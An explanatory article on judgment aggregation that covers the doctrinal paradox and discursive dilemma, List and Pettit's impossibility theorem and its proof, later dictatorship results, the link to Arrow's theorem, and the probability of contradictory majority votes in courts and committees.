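# Premise-based and conclusion-based group decisions: List and Pettit on judgment aggregation, group agency and the pull of the group on its members

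## Why majority votes on linked questions can contradict each other

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' judgments on connected questions into judgments of its own. Courts with more than one judge, promotions committees, company boards, trusts and political parties all face this task. The field began with the observation that majority voting can produce contradictions. When the answers to some questions settle the answer to another, a group can vote honestly on each question and reach answers that contradict one another, even though every member's own answers are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the field its first formal model in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They also proved there that the problem extends well beyond majority voting, and later used the result in their account of groups as agents.

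### The breach-of-contract case

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract was in place and the defendant's behaviour would have breached a contract of that kind. These are separate issues, so a judge can think, as Judge B does, that the behaviour would have breached such a contract but that no valid contract existed.

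| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| Breach? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2–1 |
| Liable? | No | No | Yes | No, 2–1 |

Judge A finds a valid contract that the defendant kept, and so finds no liability. Judge B finds that the defendant broke the contract's terms but that the contract was void, and so also finds no liability. Judge C finds both a valid contract and a breach, and holds the defendant liable. None of them has made a mistake in logic, yet majorities find a valid contract (A and C) and a breach (B and C), but no liability (A and B).

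The verdict therefore depends on which votes the court counts. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each issue and the court derives its verdict from the results. Majorities find that there was a contract and a breach, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge reasons alone to a verdict and the court counts only the verdicts, which favour the defendant by two to one. If the court lets all three majority votes stand, it holds that the defendant broke a valid contract but is not liable, which the law rules out.

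Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, legal scholars at New York University, made this example up. Their paper *The One and the Many* (1993) is about appeal courts and also examines real cases, but according to Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, those were too intricate to make the point strikingly. Mongin thinks the result seems paradoxical because there is a good argument for each way of counting. Counting the judges' votes on the verdict respects the decision each would have reached alone, while counting their votes on each issue ensures that the court's decision rests on the kind of reasons the law admits.

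### A unanimous "no" and a retrial

The gap between the two procedures can be wider than in the contract case. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines the employee-owners of a company deciding whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to settle the matter on three points: whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would be effective, and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Employees who answer yes to all three will vote for the sacrifice, and the rest will vote against it.

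| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

All three employees oppose giving up their pay rise. But if a chairperson holds a vote on each of the three points and derives the decision from the results, they give it up. Each employee rejects a different point, which is enough reason to oppose the sacrifice, but the other two accept that point, so it passes by two votes to one.

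In both cases the premises are linked by "and". The problem also arises with "or", but there majorities can reject each premise and still accept the conclusion. Suppose that an appellant should get a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
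| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

The law requires a retrial if either of two grounds is present. Judge C thinks both are absent, while the other two judges each accept a different ground, so two of the three think the law requires a retrial. But a majority rejects each ground, so the premise-based procedure denies the retrial, provided that a bare majority is enough to reject a ground. Pettit points out that "or" adds nothing logically new, because "p or q" is the same claim as "it is not the case that both p and q are false".

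Which procedure makes a conclusion easier to reach depends on how many of the premises it needs. When it needs every premise, a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts each premise, so the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion whenever the conclusion-based one does, and sometimes when it does not. When one premise is enough, the conclusion is harder to reach under the premise-based procedure. A defendant who can be convicted only if every part of a test is met therefore does better when the judges vote directly on the verdict, as does an appellant who needs only one good ground out of several.

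### Majorities made up of different people

In all of these cases, the majority votes contradict each other because too few people belong to every majority. As List and Pettit put it, the intersection of the majorities is a minority. In the contract case, A and C form the majority on the contract, and B and C the majority on the breach. Only C is in both, so only C supports liability. In the workplace case, the three majorities are A with C, B with C, and A with B, and no employee belongs to all three.

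If a share *a* of the group accepts one premise and a share *b* accepts another, the share that accepts both can be as low as *a* + *b* − 1. When two-thirds accept each premise, as few as one-third may accept both, as in the court case, where only Judge C does. If two-thirds also accept a third premise, possibly no one accepts all three, as in the workplace case. In an assembly of 100 where 60 members accept each of two premises, as few as 20 may accept both. But if more than three-quarters of the members accept each of two premises, more than half must accept both, and the two procedures cannot disagree. With three premises, this threshold rises to five-sixths. The risk of disagreement therefore grows as majorities get narrower and premises more numerous.

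### The vocabulary

Four terms are enough to state the problem for any group. A *proposition* is a statement that a member or the group accepts or rejects. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. If *p* stands for "there was a valid contract", *q* for "there was a breach" and *r* for "the defendant is liable", the court's agenda has six members: *p*, *q*, *r*, not-*p*, not-*q* and not-*r*. A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that one member, or the group, accepts. Judge A's judgment set is *p*, not-*q*, not-*r*. A *profile* is the list of all the members' judgment sets.

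An *aggregation rule* assigns a group judgment set to every profile it admits. Under *proposition-by-proposition majority voting*, the group considers each proposition separately and accepts those that most members accept. The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures are also aggregation rules. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) defines the conclusion-based rule as producing a judgment only on the conclusion, so under it the court reaches a verdict but has no official view on the contract or the breach.

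List and Pettit set three standards for judgment sets. A set is *complete* if it takes a side on every issue, *consistent* if it never contains both a proposition and its negation, and *deductively closed* if it contains whatever on the agenda follows from it. Each judge's set meets all three. Under proposition-by-proposition majority voting, the court accepts *p*, *q* and not-*r*. That set is complete and consistent, but it is not deductively closed, because *r* follows from *p* and *q* under the law and is missing. If the court adds *r*, the set becomes inconsistent, because it then contains both *r* and not-*r*.

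Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the law of contract leaves four of them open to a judge: yes to everything, or "not liable" together with at most one yes on the premises. Three judges with four options each can produce 64 profiles. Majority voting yields a contradiction in six of them, and those six are all the same split with the judges in different seats: one judge accepts both premises, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. (Six in 64 is no estimate of how often courts run into the problem, since judges who have heard the same evidence do not pick their positions at random.)

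Majority votes can contradict each other even without a law or an agreed division into premises and conclusion. List gives the example of a government that must accept or reject each of three propositions: that it can afford a budget deficit, that if it can afford a deficit it should spend more on health care, and that it should spend more on health care. One third of the members accept all three, another third accept only the first, and the rest accept only the second. A majority therefore accepts each of the first two propositions, but a majority also rejects the third, which follows from them.

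### Degrees of belief and rankings

List and Pettit treat judgment as all-or-nothing, so a person may judge that something is probable to a certain degree but cannot judge *to a certain degree* that it is so. Groups that combine degrees of belief instead can avoid the contradiction. List notes that if every member's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so does any weighted average of them. In the contract table, counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0 gives averages of two-thirds for the contract, two-thirds for the breach and one-third for liability. These numbers are coherent, since two events can each have a probability of two-thirds and occur together with a probability of one-third. The contradiction appears only when the court converts each number separately into a yes or a no. A court that has to find for one side or the other must turn a number into a yes or a no at some point.

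Judging also differs from ranking options by preference. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) illustrated the difference in *Unpacking the Court* with two examples. In the first, a parent lets three children vote on whether to go to the movies or play miniature golf, because the outing should reflect what they want. None of the children is mistaken if they disagree. In the second, three stewards at a horse race rule on whether one jockey improperly cut off another. If the stewards disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives each of them a reason to reconsider.

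Majority voting can also fail with rankings, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If one voter ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another *y*, *z*, *x* and another *z*, *x*, *y*, then majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so the group's preferences run in a circle. List shows that this is a special case of the problem with judgments. The three propositions are "*x* is preferable to *y*", "*y* is preferable to *z*" and "*x* is preferable to *z*", and the requirement that rankings not run in circles takes the place of the law of contract. The voters' answers then form the same pattern as the judges'. One voter accepts all three propositions, each of the others accepts one of the first two and rejects the rest, and the majority accepts the first two and rejects the last.

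### From doctrinal paradox to discursive dilemma

Several writers noticed the problem before it had a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca in 1921, though Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) dates Vacca's paper to 1922. In 1952, Georges Guilbaud, a French scholar of social mathematics, extended Condorcet's reasoning from preferences to opinions of every kind. Mongin reports that List and Pettit did not know of Guilbaud's work when they wrote theirs.

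The modern literature descends from a 1986 article in which Kornhauser and Sager complained that theories of judging treated it as a solitary act. The closing pages contain a case with the same structure as the retrial case, although Mongin says the paradox is absent from the article. A defendant appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and biased jury selection. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A vote on each issue upholds the conviction, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager call this outcome paradoxical, but Kornhauser named the problem the *doctrinal paradox* only in 1992, and the contract case followed in 1993. Pettit recast the problem as the *discursive dilemma* in 2001, and the theorem came a year later.

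Pettit's new name reflects a change in the problem itself as well as a move out of the courtroom. In the lawyers' version, the paradox is a clash between two methods of reaching a verdict. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) returned to the contract case in *The Many as One* and entered the court's view of liability in their table as "Y / N", one answer for each method. In List and Pettit's version, the group takes a majority vote on every question, the entry for liability is simply "no", and the contradiction lies within the group's own judgment set. Mongin regards this as the real difference between the two ideas and says it opened the subject to formal logic.

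Pettit also adds an option that the lawyers had set aside as irrelevant. A group whose majority votes conflict can give up its vote on the conclusion, as the premise-based procedure requires, or it can keep that vote and give up one of the premises. The court would then hold that there was a contract, that the defendant is not liable, and therefore that there was no breach, against the votes of two judges. That would be strange in a court, where the law fixes which issues decide the case. The employees might find it natural, since all of them oppose the sacrifice, but they would still have to choose which premise to drop, and the vote counts don't help because each premise passed by two votes to one.

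Groups therefore face what Pettit calls a dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority, or even, as in the workplace example, all of its members. Pettit calls the second option *collectivising reason*. Groups that never vote on premises and conclusion together face the same choice, because a new question may depend on answers they gave months earlier.

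Mongin thinks the more general version loses something. List and Pettit add the legal rule to the agenda as another proposition, "liable if and only if contract and breach", for the judges to vote on like the rest. Judges do not normally vote on whether the law of contract holds, and the law may be better understood as a command or a rule than as a statement that is true or false. The objection is strong for courts and for any committee that applies criteria set by someone else. It is much weaker for a party drafting its programme or an association writing its constitution, because the members choose the governing principles themselves and can vote on them like anything else.

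## How to tell whether a voting rule can produce contradictions

List and Pettit proved that if a voting rule gives every member equal weight and applies one standard to every proposition, then for some combination of members' judgments it leaves the group with judgments that are incomplete or contradictory, or that omit their own consequences. A group whose majority votes contradict each other therefore can't rule out all three failures by requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity, or by letting a minority carry a proposition.

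### What the theorem requires of a rule

The agenda needs only two propositions *p* and *q* that can be true or false independently, the compound "*p* and *q*", and the negations of all three. In the contract case the law makes liability equivalent to the compound, so *r* stands for "*p* and *q*" here. The group has *n* members, at least two, with judgment sets *J*₁ to *J*ₙ, and an aggregation rule *F* gives the group the judgment set *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ).

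*Universal domain* is the requirement that *F* give a result for every profile in which each member's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. List and Pettit think this is hard to dispute, because a satisfactory rule must work whichever profile occurs. Real members are often less logical, but the theorem still holds for them, because a rule that fails for some group of perfectly logical members still fails when more profiles are allowed.

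*Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same when members swap judgment sets. In symbols, *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) = *F*(*J*σ₍₁₎, …, *J*σ₍ₙ₎) for every reordering σ of the members. The result may depend on how many people accept a proposition, but not on who they are.

*Systematicity* requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions. Let *d*ᵢ(φ) be 1 if member *i* accepts proposition φ and 0 if not. A rule is systematic if there is a single function *f*, with values 0 and 1, such that for every profile and every φ, the group accepts φ exactly when *f*(*d*₁(φ), …, *d*ₙ(φ)) = 1.

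Under anonymity and systematicity together, the group's response to a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. A rule that meets both conditions can therefore be written as a list of the numbers of accepting members that make the group accept. For three judges, majority voting is the list 2, 3 and unanimity is the list 3. Stranger rules also qualify, such as "accept whatever an odd number of members accept".

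List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can guarantee the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set.

List and Pettit note that "consistent" here means only that no proposition is accepted along with its own negation, so the court's majority judgments in the contract case failed only on deductive closure. Without closure the theorem would be false, since majority voting in any group with an odd number of members meets every other requirement. Later authors usually require completeness and consistency in the ordinary sense, that all the accepted propositions can be true together. This is equivalent to requiring completeness, the weaker consistency and closure. If a complete and consistent set in the ordinary sense entailed a proposition that it did not contain, completeness would put the negation in the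 set, making it inconsistent.

### The proof

The argument is simplest with three judges. If *k* of them accept a proposition, 3 − *k* accept its negation, and the group must accept exactly one of the two, so exactly one of 1 and 2 is a winning number. In the contract case, *p*, *q* and not-*r* have two supporters each, while *r*, not-*p* and not-*q* have one each. If 2 is the winning number, the court accepts *p*, *q* and not-*r*, which is a contradiction. If 1 is, the court accepts *r* while rejecting both *p* and *q*, which is also a contradiction.

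For larger groups, List and Pettit keep those three judges and add members in opposing pairs. One member of each pair accepts everything and the other rejects everything, so their votes cancel out.

| Member | *p* | *q* | *r* | not-*r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4, 6, 8, … | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5, 7, 9, … | No | No | No | Yes |

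Universal domain is what obliges the rule to handle this profile, since each row is a judgment set that a logical person could hold.

Suppose first that *n* is even. Then exactly half the members accept *r* and half accept not-*r*. Systematicity and anonymity require the group to treat the two alike, so it accepts both or neither. Accepting both violates consistency, and accepting neither violates completeness. This half of the proof doesn't use closure or the link between *r* and its parts, because a tied vote on a single question is enough.

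The case of odd *n* matters because it shows that the theorem does not depend on tied votes. Here *p*, *q* and not-*r* each have (*n* + 1)/2 supporters. The supporters differ, but anonymity makes their identities irrelevant, and systematicity requires the rule to treat the three propositions alike. So the group accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept *r* too, which violates consistency. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept *r*, because it has not accepted not-*r*. But *r* entails *p*, so closure requires it to accept *p*, which it has not done.

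In a group of five, *p*, *q* and not-*r* have three supporters each and *r*, which is the proposition "*p* and *q*", has two. Majority voting accepts *p*, *q* and not-*r*, which is a contradiction. A rule that requires four votes accepts nothing, so its output is incomplete. A rule that adopts the minority view on each proposition accepts *r* but rejects both *p* and *q*, which is also a contradiction.

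### Systematicity against independence

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It combines independence with what List calls neutrality. Independence requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and neutrality requires the same standard for every proposition. Neutrality is easy to question. A court may have good reason to make "liable" harder to establish than "not liable", and a safety board may want to make "the reactor is safe" harder to establish than "the reactor is not safe".

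If the group keeps independence and gives up neutrality, there is a workable rule for the agenda in the theorem. The group accepts *p* if every member accepts it, and otherwise accepts not-*p*. It does the same for *q* and *r*. Everyone accepts *r* exactly when everyone accepts both *p* and *q*, so the group's three judgments are always consistent. The rule works for every profile, treats members equally and always accepts either a proposition or its negation. It fails systematicity because *p* needs every vote while not-*p* needs only one.

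The drawback in the contract case is that the court would hold that there was no valid contract and no breach, although two of the three judges thought otherwise on each point. Any single judge could prevent a finding of liability.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, give this rule for an agenda that looks different, with the propositions *a*, "if *a* then *b*" and *b*. Their version accepts *a* only if everyone does, and accepts each of the other two if anyone does. Reading *b* as not-*q* turns one agenda into the other. List and Pettit left open whether the impossibility would persist if a rule had to apply the same standard only to propositions with the same logical form. For this agenda, at least, it does not, because the rule treats *p* and *q* alike, and their negations alike.

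To see whether a less extreme rule could also work, suppose a rule satisfies universal domain and independence, always gives a complete, consistent and closed result, and follows the members whenever they are unanimous. A set of members is *winning* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition when exactly those members accept it.

Suppose only the members of *C* accept *p*, while everybody accepts *q*. Then exactly the members of *C* accept *r*. The group accepts *q*, so it must accept both *p* and *r* or reject both. Hence *C* is winning for *p* exactly when it is winning for *r*. The same argument with *p* and *q* swapped works for *q*, so *p*, *q* and *r* have the same winning sets.

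Now let *C* accept *p* while another set, *D*, accepts *q*. Only the people in both sets accept *r*. The group must accept *r* exactly when it accepts *p* and *q*, so the overlap of *C* and *D* is winning exactly when both *C* and *D* are. The overlap of any two winning sets is therefore winning too. It cannot be empty, because then everyone would reject *r* and the group would have to reject it as well. Taking overlaps repeatedly gives a smallest winning set, *M*, and a set of members is winning exactly when it contains all of *M*.

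So under every such rule the group accepts *p*, *q* or *r* only when everyone in *M* does. Dietrich and List call these rules oligarchic. If all members count equally, *M* has to be the whole group, and the only rule left is the one that gives everyone a veto. If *M* is smaller, only its members have a veto. If the group insists on systematicity after all, *M* can have only one member, because two or more might disagree about *p*. Then neither *p* nor not-*p* would have the support of all of *M*, and the group would take no side.

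List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) reach a similar result without completeness in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, where the "voters" are rival ways of drawing the boundary of a vague word such as "bald". They show that when an agenda contains the negations and conjunctions of all its propositions, only one rule has closed results, satisfies independence, agrees with unanimous profiles and gives every voter some influence. Under that rule, the group accepts what every voter accepts and takes no side on the rest.

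### From equal weight to dictatorship

Anonymity excludes dictators, but it also excludes a chair's casting vote and double weight for an expert's vote. Allowing such unequal weights does not avoid the impossibility. In 2006 Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees kept the agenda and the other conditions of the 2002 theorem, dropped anonymity, and proved that the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group's judgments are always those of one fixed member. The argument about *M* gives the same result, because on this agenda a systematic rule cannot go against a unanimous vote without producing a contradiction.

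Other theorems assume only independence, which is weaker than systematicity, but they need a richer agenda. Pauly and van Hees, and separately Dietrich, showed that on such agendas the only rules that meet the conditions are dictatorships and constant rules, under which the group's judgments are the same however anyone votes. Mongin weakened independence further, requiring it only for propositions without logical connectives, but added the condition that the group accept whatever all its members accept. He showed that on a certain class of agendas, only dictatorships meet these conditions.

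List shows that majority voting can produce contradictions exactly when the agenda contains a set of three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from the set can. In the contract case, *p*, *q* and not-*r* are such a set. Suppose each third of the group rejects a different one of three propositions in the set and accepts the rest. Every proposition in the set then has at least a two-thirds majority, so the group accepts them all.

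Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction if every contradiction on the agenda comes down to a clash between two propositions and each member's own judgments are consistent. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two clashing propositions could both pass only if someone accepted both. A committee that votes on whether to spend at least one million, at least two million and at least three million has an agenda of this kind. List calls agendas without this property *non-simple*.

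For other rules three more notions are needed.

An agenda is *even-number-negatable* if it contains a set of propositions that is inconsistent, though every smaller selection from it is consistent, and that becomes consistent when an even number of its members change to their negations. In the contract case, changing *p* and *q* turns the set *p*, *q*, not-*r* into not-*p*, not-*q*, not-*r*, which is consistent. Few agendas lack the property. The exceptions use no connective but "not" and "if and only if", and for them a rule does exist, though a perverse one. Let three members judge *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*", and let the group accept whatever an odd number of them accept. This rule is anonymous and systematic, and its results are always consistent. (List and Pettit remark that connectives other than "and" would give a similar impossibility. For "if and only if", in groups of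 odd size, that is not so.)

*Monotonicity* means that a proposition the group accepts must still be accepted if it gains a supporter. This excludes the odd-number rule, under which a proposition passes with one supporter but fails with two.

An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of inferences leads from each proposition on it to every other. Each step may use further propositions from the agenda as extra premises, provided that these are compatible with the step's starting point and also with the negation of its end point. Under independence, any set of voters *C* that can carry one proposition in a chain can also carry the next. Suppose that *a* entails *b* with the help of some extra premises. Let everyone accept the extra premises, let the members of *C* accept both *a* and *b*, and let everyone else reject both. If *C* can carry *a*, the group accepts *a* and the extra premises,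 so it must accept *b*, which only *C* supports. Every proposition on a totally blocked agenda therefore has the same winning sets, so independence implies neutrality.

The contract agenda is not totally blocked. Steps lead from *p* to *r* (given *q*) and from *p* to not-*q* (given not-*r*), but none leads from a negation back to *p*, *q* or *r*. This allows a consistent rule that makes *p*, *q* and *r* hard to accept and easy to reject.

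The table below summarizes the theorems in List's review for groups of three or more. Each theorem also assumes universal domain and complete, consistent results.

| Further conditions on the rule | Agendas that leave only dictatorships |
| --- | --- |
| Systematicity | Non-simple and even-number-negatable |
| Systematicity and monotonicity | Non-simple |
| Independence and agreement with unanimous profiles | Totally blocked and even-number-negatable |
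| Independence, agreement with unanimous profiles and monotonicity | Totally blocked |

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved the two results with monotonicity, originally as theorems about strategic voting. Dietrich and List proved the result for systematicity alone, which also allows an "inverse dictator", a member whose every judgment the group reverses. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman proved the fourth, and Dietrich and List independently found half of it. All four hold in both directions, so an agenda without the stated property always has some rule that is not a dictatorship. That rule may still be unattractive, since Dietrich and List show that on the agenda *a*, "if *a* then *b*", *b*, every rule with independence gives at least one member a veto.

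*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) uses the same method to extend the dictatorship results to agendas about what is possible or necessary. It places the condition on the structure of possible worlds behind the statements.

### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

The model for all of this work is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which concerns groups that rank options by preference. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority voting is the only procedure that always gives an outcome, treats voters equally, treats the options equally, and responds to a change of vote in the direction of the change. With three or more options, majority preferences can run in a circle. Arrow showed that no method of turning members' rankings into a group ranking can then work for every combination of individual rankings, rank *x* above *y* whenever everyone does,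 rank *x* and *y* based only on how members rank those two, and avoid making one member a dictator.

In a 2004 companion paper, List and Pettit compared Arrow's theorem with their own 2002 theorem and found that neither follows in any simple way from the other. Arrow's condition about pairs of options corresponds to independence, which is weaker than the systematicity that the 2002 theorem assumes, and his ban on dictators is weaker than its anonymity condition. But Arrow also requires respect for unanimous preferences, which the 2002 theorem does not.

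Rankings can be translated into judgments, as in Condorcet's example, but judgments translate less well into rankings. One could treat each possible judgment set as an option and suppose that members prefer their own. However, this gives only each member's favourite, not how a member who accepts *p* and *q* would rank the remaining judgment sets.

The later theorems close the gap. Dokow and Holzman's result for independence and unanimity generalises Arrow's theorem, because an agenda of comparisons among three or more options is totally blocked. For example, "*x* is preferable to *y*" and "*y* to *z*" together entail "*x* to *z*". That conclusion and "*y* to *x*" entail "*y* to *z*", which with "*z* to *x*" entails "*y* to *x*", the opposite of the starting point. In the contract case, no such route leads from a rejection back to an acceptance. Rankings therefore leave a group worse off than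 judgments often do. Arrow's conditions cannot be met once there are three options, whereas Dietrich and List observe that many of the agendas in the literature on judgments allow rules that are not dictatorships.

Combining estimates of quantities can also produce contradictions. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two.

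| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the group's medians and averages do not. The median factors, 106,000 and 26 million, multiply to 2,756 billion, and the average factors multiply to 3,090 billion, neither of which matches the corresponding total. Averaging kept the judges' degrees of belief coherent because the laws of probability involve only sums, but it fails here because one quantity is the product of the others.

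### How often majority voting fails

These theorems all concern whether contradictions can occur, but a designer will also want to know how likely they are. Suppose that each member is independently and equally likely to hold each of the four possible positions: both premises, only *p*, only *q*, or neither. With three members, 6 of the 64 possible profiles are contradictory, so the chance of a contradiction is about 9 per cent.

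The chance of a contradiction rises towards one in four as the group grows. If a member is equally likely to hold any of the four positions, their views on *p* and *q* are like two separate tosses of a fair coin. In a group of odd size, *p* and *q* therefore each have a one-half chance of majority support, and the chance that both have it is one quarter. A contradiction follows unless a majority also accepts *r*. With three members, majorities accept both premises in 16 of the 64 profiles, and a majority also accepts *r* in 10 of those, so the other 6 are contradictory. In a large group only about a quarter of the members accept *r*, so a majority almost never accepts it, and nearly all the cases with majorities for both premises are contradictory.

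Perfect indifference between the four positions is a special case. List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, worked out what happens in other cases. The percentages below come from the 2002 working version of that article, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, and apply when members judge independently of one another.

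| Chance that a member accepts both / only *p* / only *q* / neither | 3 members | 11 | 31 | 101 | 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 11 | 32 | 50 | 71 | over 99 |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12 | 36 | 52 | 58 | 74 |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12 | 34 | 44 | 42 | 26 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22 | 62 | 91 | over 99 | over 99 |

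In a large group, the share of members who hold each position is close to its probability. Majority voting contradicts itself when more than half accept *p*, more than half accept *q*, and fewer than half accept both. If the probabilities meet these three conditions, the chance of a contradiction approaches certainty as the group grows. If they clearly fail any one of them, it approaches zero. In the second row, each premise has 55 per cent support and the conjunction has 30, so a lean of five points towards "both" is enough to make a contradiction nearly certain in an assembly of a thousand. In the third row, *q* has only 49 per cent support, so the chance falls towards zero, but slowly. For a bench of three judges, these leanings make little difference, and only the extreme last row raises the chance above 12 per cent.

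The result also depends on the members' competence, meaning their probability of judging a given premise correctly. Suppose that both premises are true and that each member is equally competent on both. A member then accepts both with a probability equal to the square of that competence. If competence is between 0.5 and about 0.71 (the square root of one half), most members get each premise right but fewer than half get both right, so the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the group grows. Above 0.71, it approaches 0. The threshold rises to about 0.79 with three premises and about 0.93 with ten. If at least one premise is false, a large group whose members are better than chance will reject it, and no contradiction arises.

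These results assume that a member's errors on *p* and *q* are unrelated. List notes that majority voting never contradicts itself in the opposite case, where each member is right about *p* exactly when right about *q*. Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, allow any correlation between members' underlying views, as long as some independent noise affects each vote. They also cover any number of premises, any logical link to the conclusion and any voting thresholds. Unless the chance of a contradiction is zero from the start, it either shrinks exponentially as the group grows, shrinks like 1/√*n*, or stays above some fixed level. The 1/√*n* case arises only when the conclusion depends on a single premise. With two or more premises, the chance therefore either becomes negligible in a large electorate or stays above a fixed level, and it stays above that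 level when members are equally likely to hold each position.

Circular majority preferences seem to be rarer than contradictory majority judgments. As the electorate grows, the chance of a circle tends to zero if voters are even slightly more likely to put the best option first than any other, whereas the chance of contradictory judgments tends to one if voters are slightly competent at judging two true premises. List thinks this fits the scarcity of documented circles, as well as a finding by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker about a Californian ballot of 1990. Voters there approved two related environmental measures and rejected a third, but fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had voted for that combination. There was no separate vote on the package, so no contradiction came to light, but such a vote would presumably have failed.

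## Which requirement to give up

Any group that votes on linked questions must break at least one of the theorem's requirements, but the designer of its procedure can choose which one. List and Pettit consider all six and think a group can do without universal domain, anonymity, systematicity or completeness, but not without consistency or deductive closure.

| Requirement given up | What the group does | Cost | A group that works this way |
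| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal domain | Votes by majority and relies on members' views lining up | No answer when they don't | A parliament with one left–right divide |
| Anonymity | Lets one member or a small body decide | Members have unequal say | A company run by its directors |
| Systematicity | Treats some propositions differently, or judges them all together | Overrules some majorities | A court that votes on the issues and derives the verdict |
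| Completeness | Accepts only what far more than half accept | Silence and stalemate | A council that acts by broad consensus |
| Consistency | Accepts all majority views and whatever follows from them | Open contradictions | None |
| Deductive closure | Accepts all majority views and ignores what follows | Contradictions one step away | None |

### Relying on members' views to line up

A group can keep majority voting if the combinations of views that cause contradictions never arise. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found a condition that rules them out, which he calls *unidimensional alignment*. It holds if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The order must be the same for every proposition, but the accepting side can change. List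 and Pettit give this example:

| | Person 3 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 5 | Person 4 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, 3–2 |
| *q* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, 3–2 |
| *p* and *q* | No | No | No | No | No | No, 5–0 |

The majority's judgments are the same as those of Person 2, who stands in the middle. The people who accept a proposition fill the line from one end without gaps, so they include Person 2 if there are at least three of them and don't if there are fewer. A majority therefore accepts a proposition exactly when Person 2 does, and since Person 2's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, so are the group's. Person 2 has no special power, because the group's judgments would be the same if the five people swapped judgment sets.

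In a group with an even number of members, the majority accepts whatever both middle members accept. Where those two disagree, the vote is tied. List points out that the group can break ties without contradiction by always siding with the same middle member.

The judges in the contract case can't form such a line. Judges A and C accept the contract, so B must stand at one end. Judges B and C accept the breach, so A must stand at the other end. That puts C, the only judge who accepts liability, between two judges who reject it.

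Alignment is most likely when one underlying disagreement explains all the others. If members range from most liberal to most conservative, and each proposition has a point on that scale where people switch from accepting it to rejecting it, their judgments are aligned, however far apart their views are. Members can even line up in different orders on taxation and criminal justice, as long as no proposition on the agenda connects the two subjects.

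Less demanding conditions also work. One that List describes, value restriction, requires every set of propositions that produces a contradiction to include two that no member accepts together. In the contract case the relevant set is *p*, *q* and not-*r*. A court of any size therefore avoids contradiction if nobody accepts both premises, if nobody accepts only the contract, or if nobody accepts only the breach.

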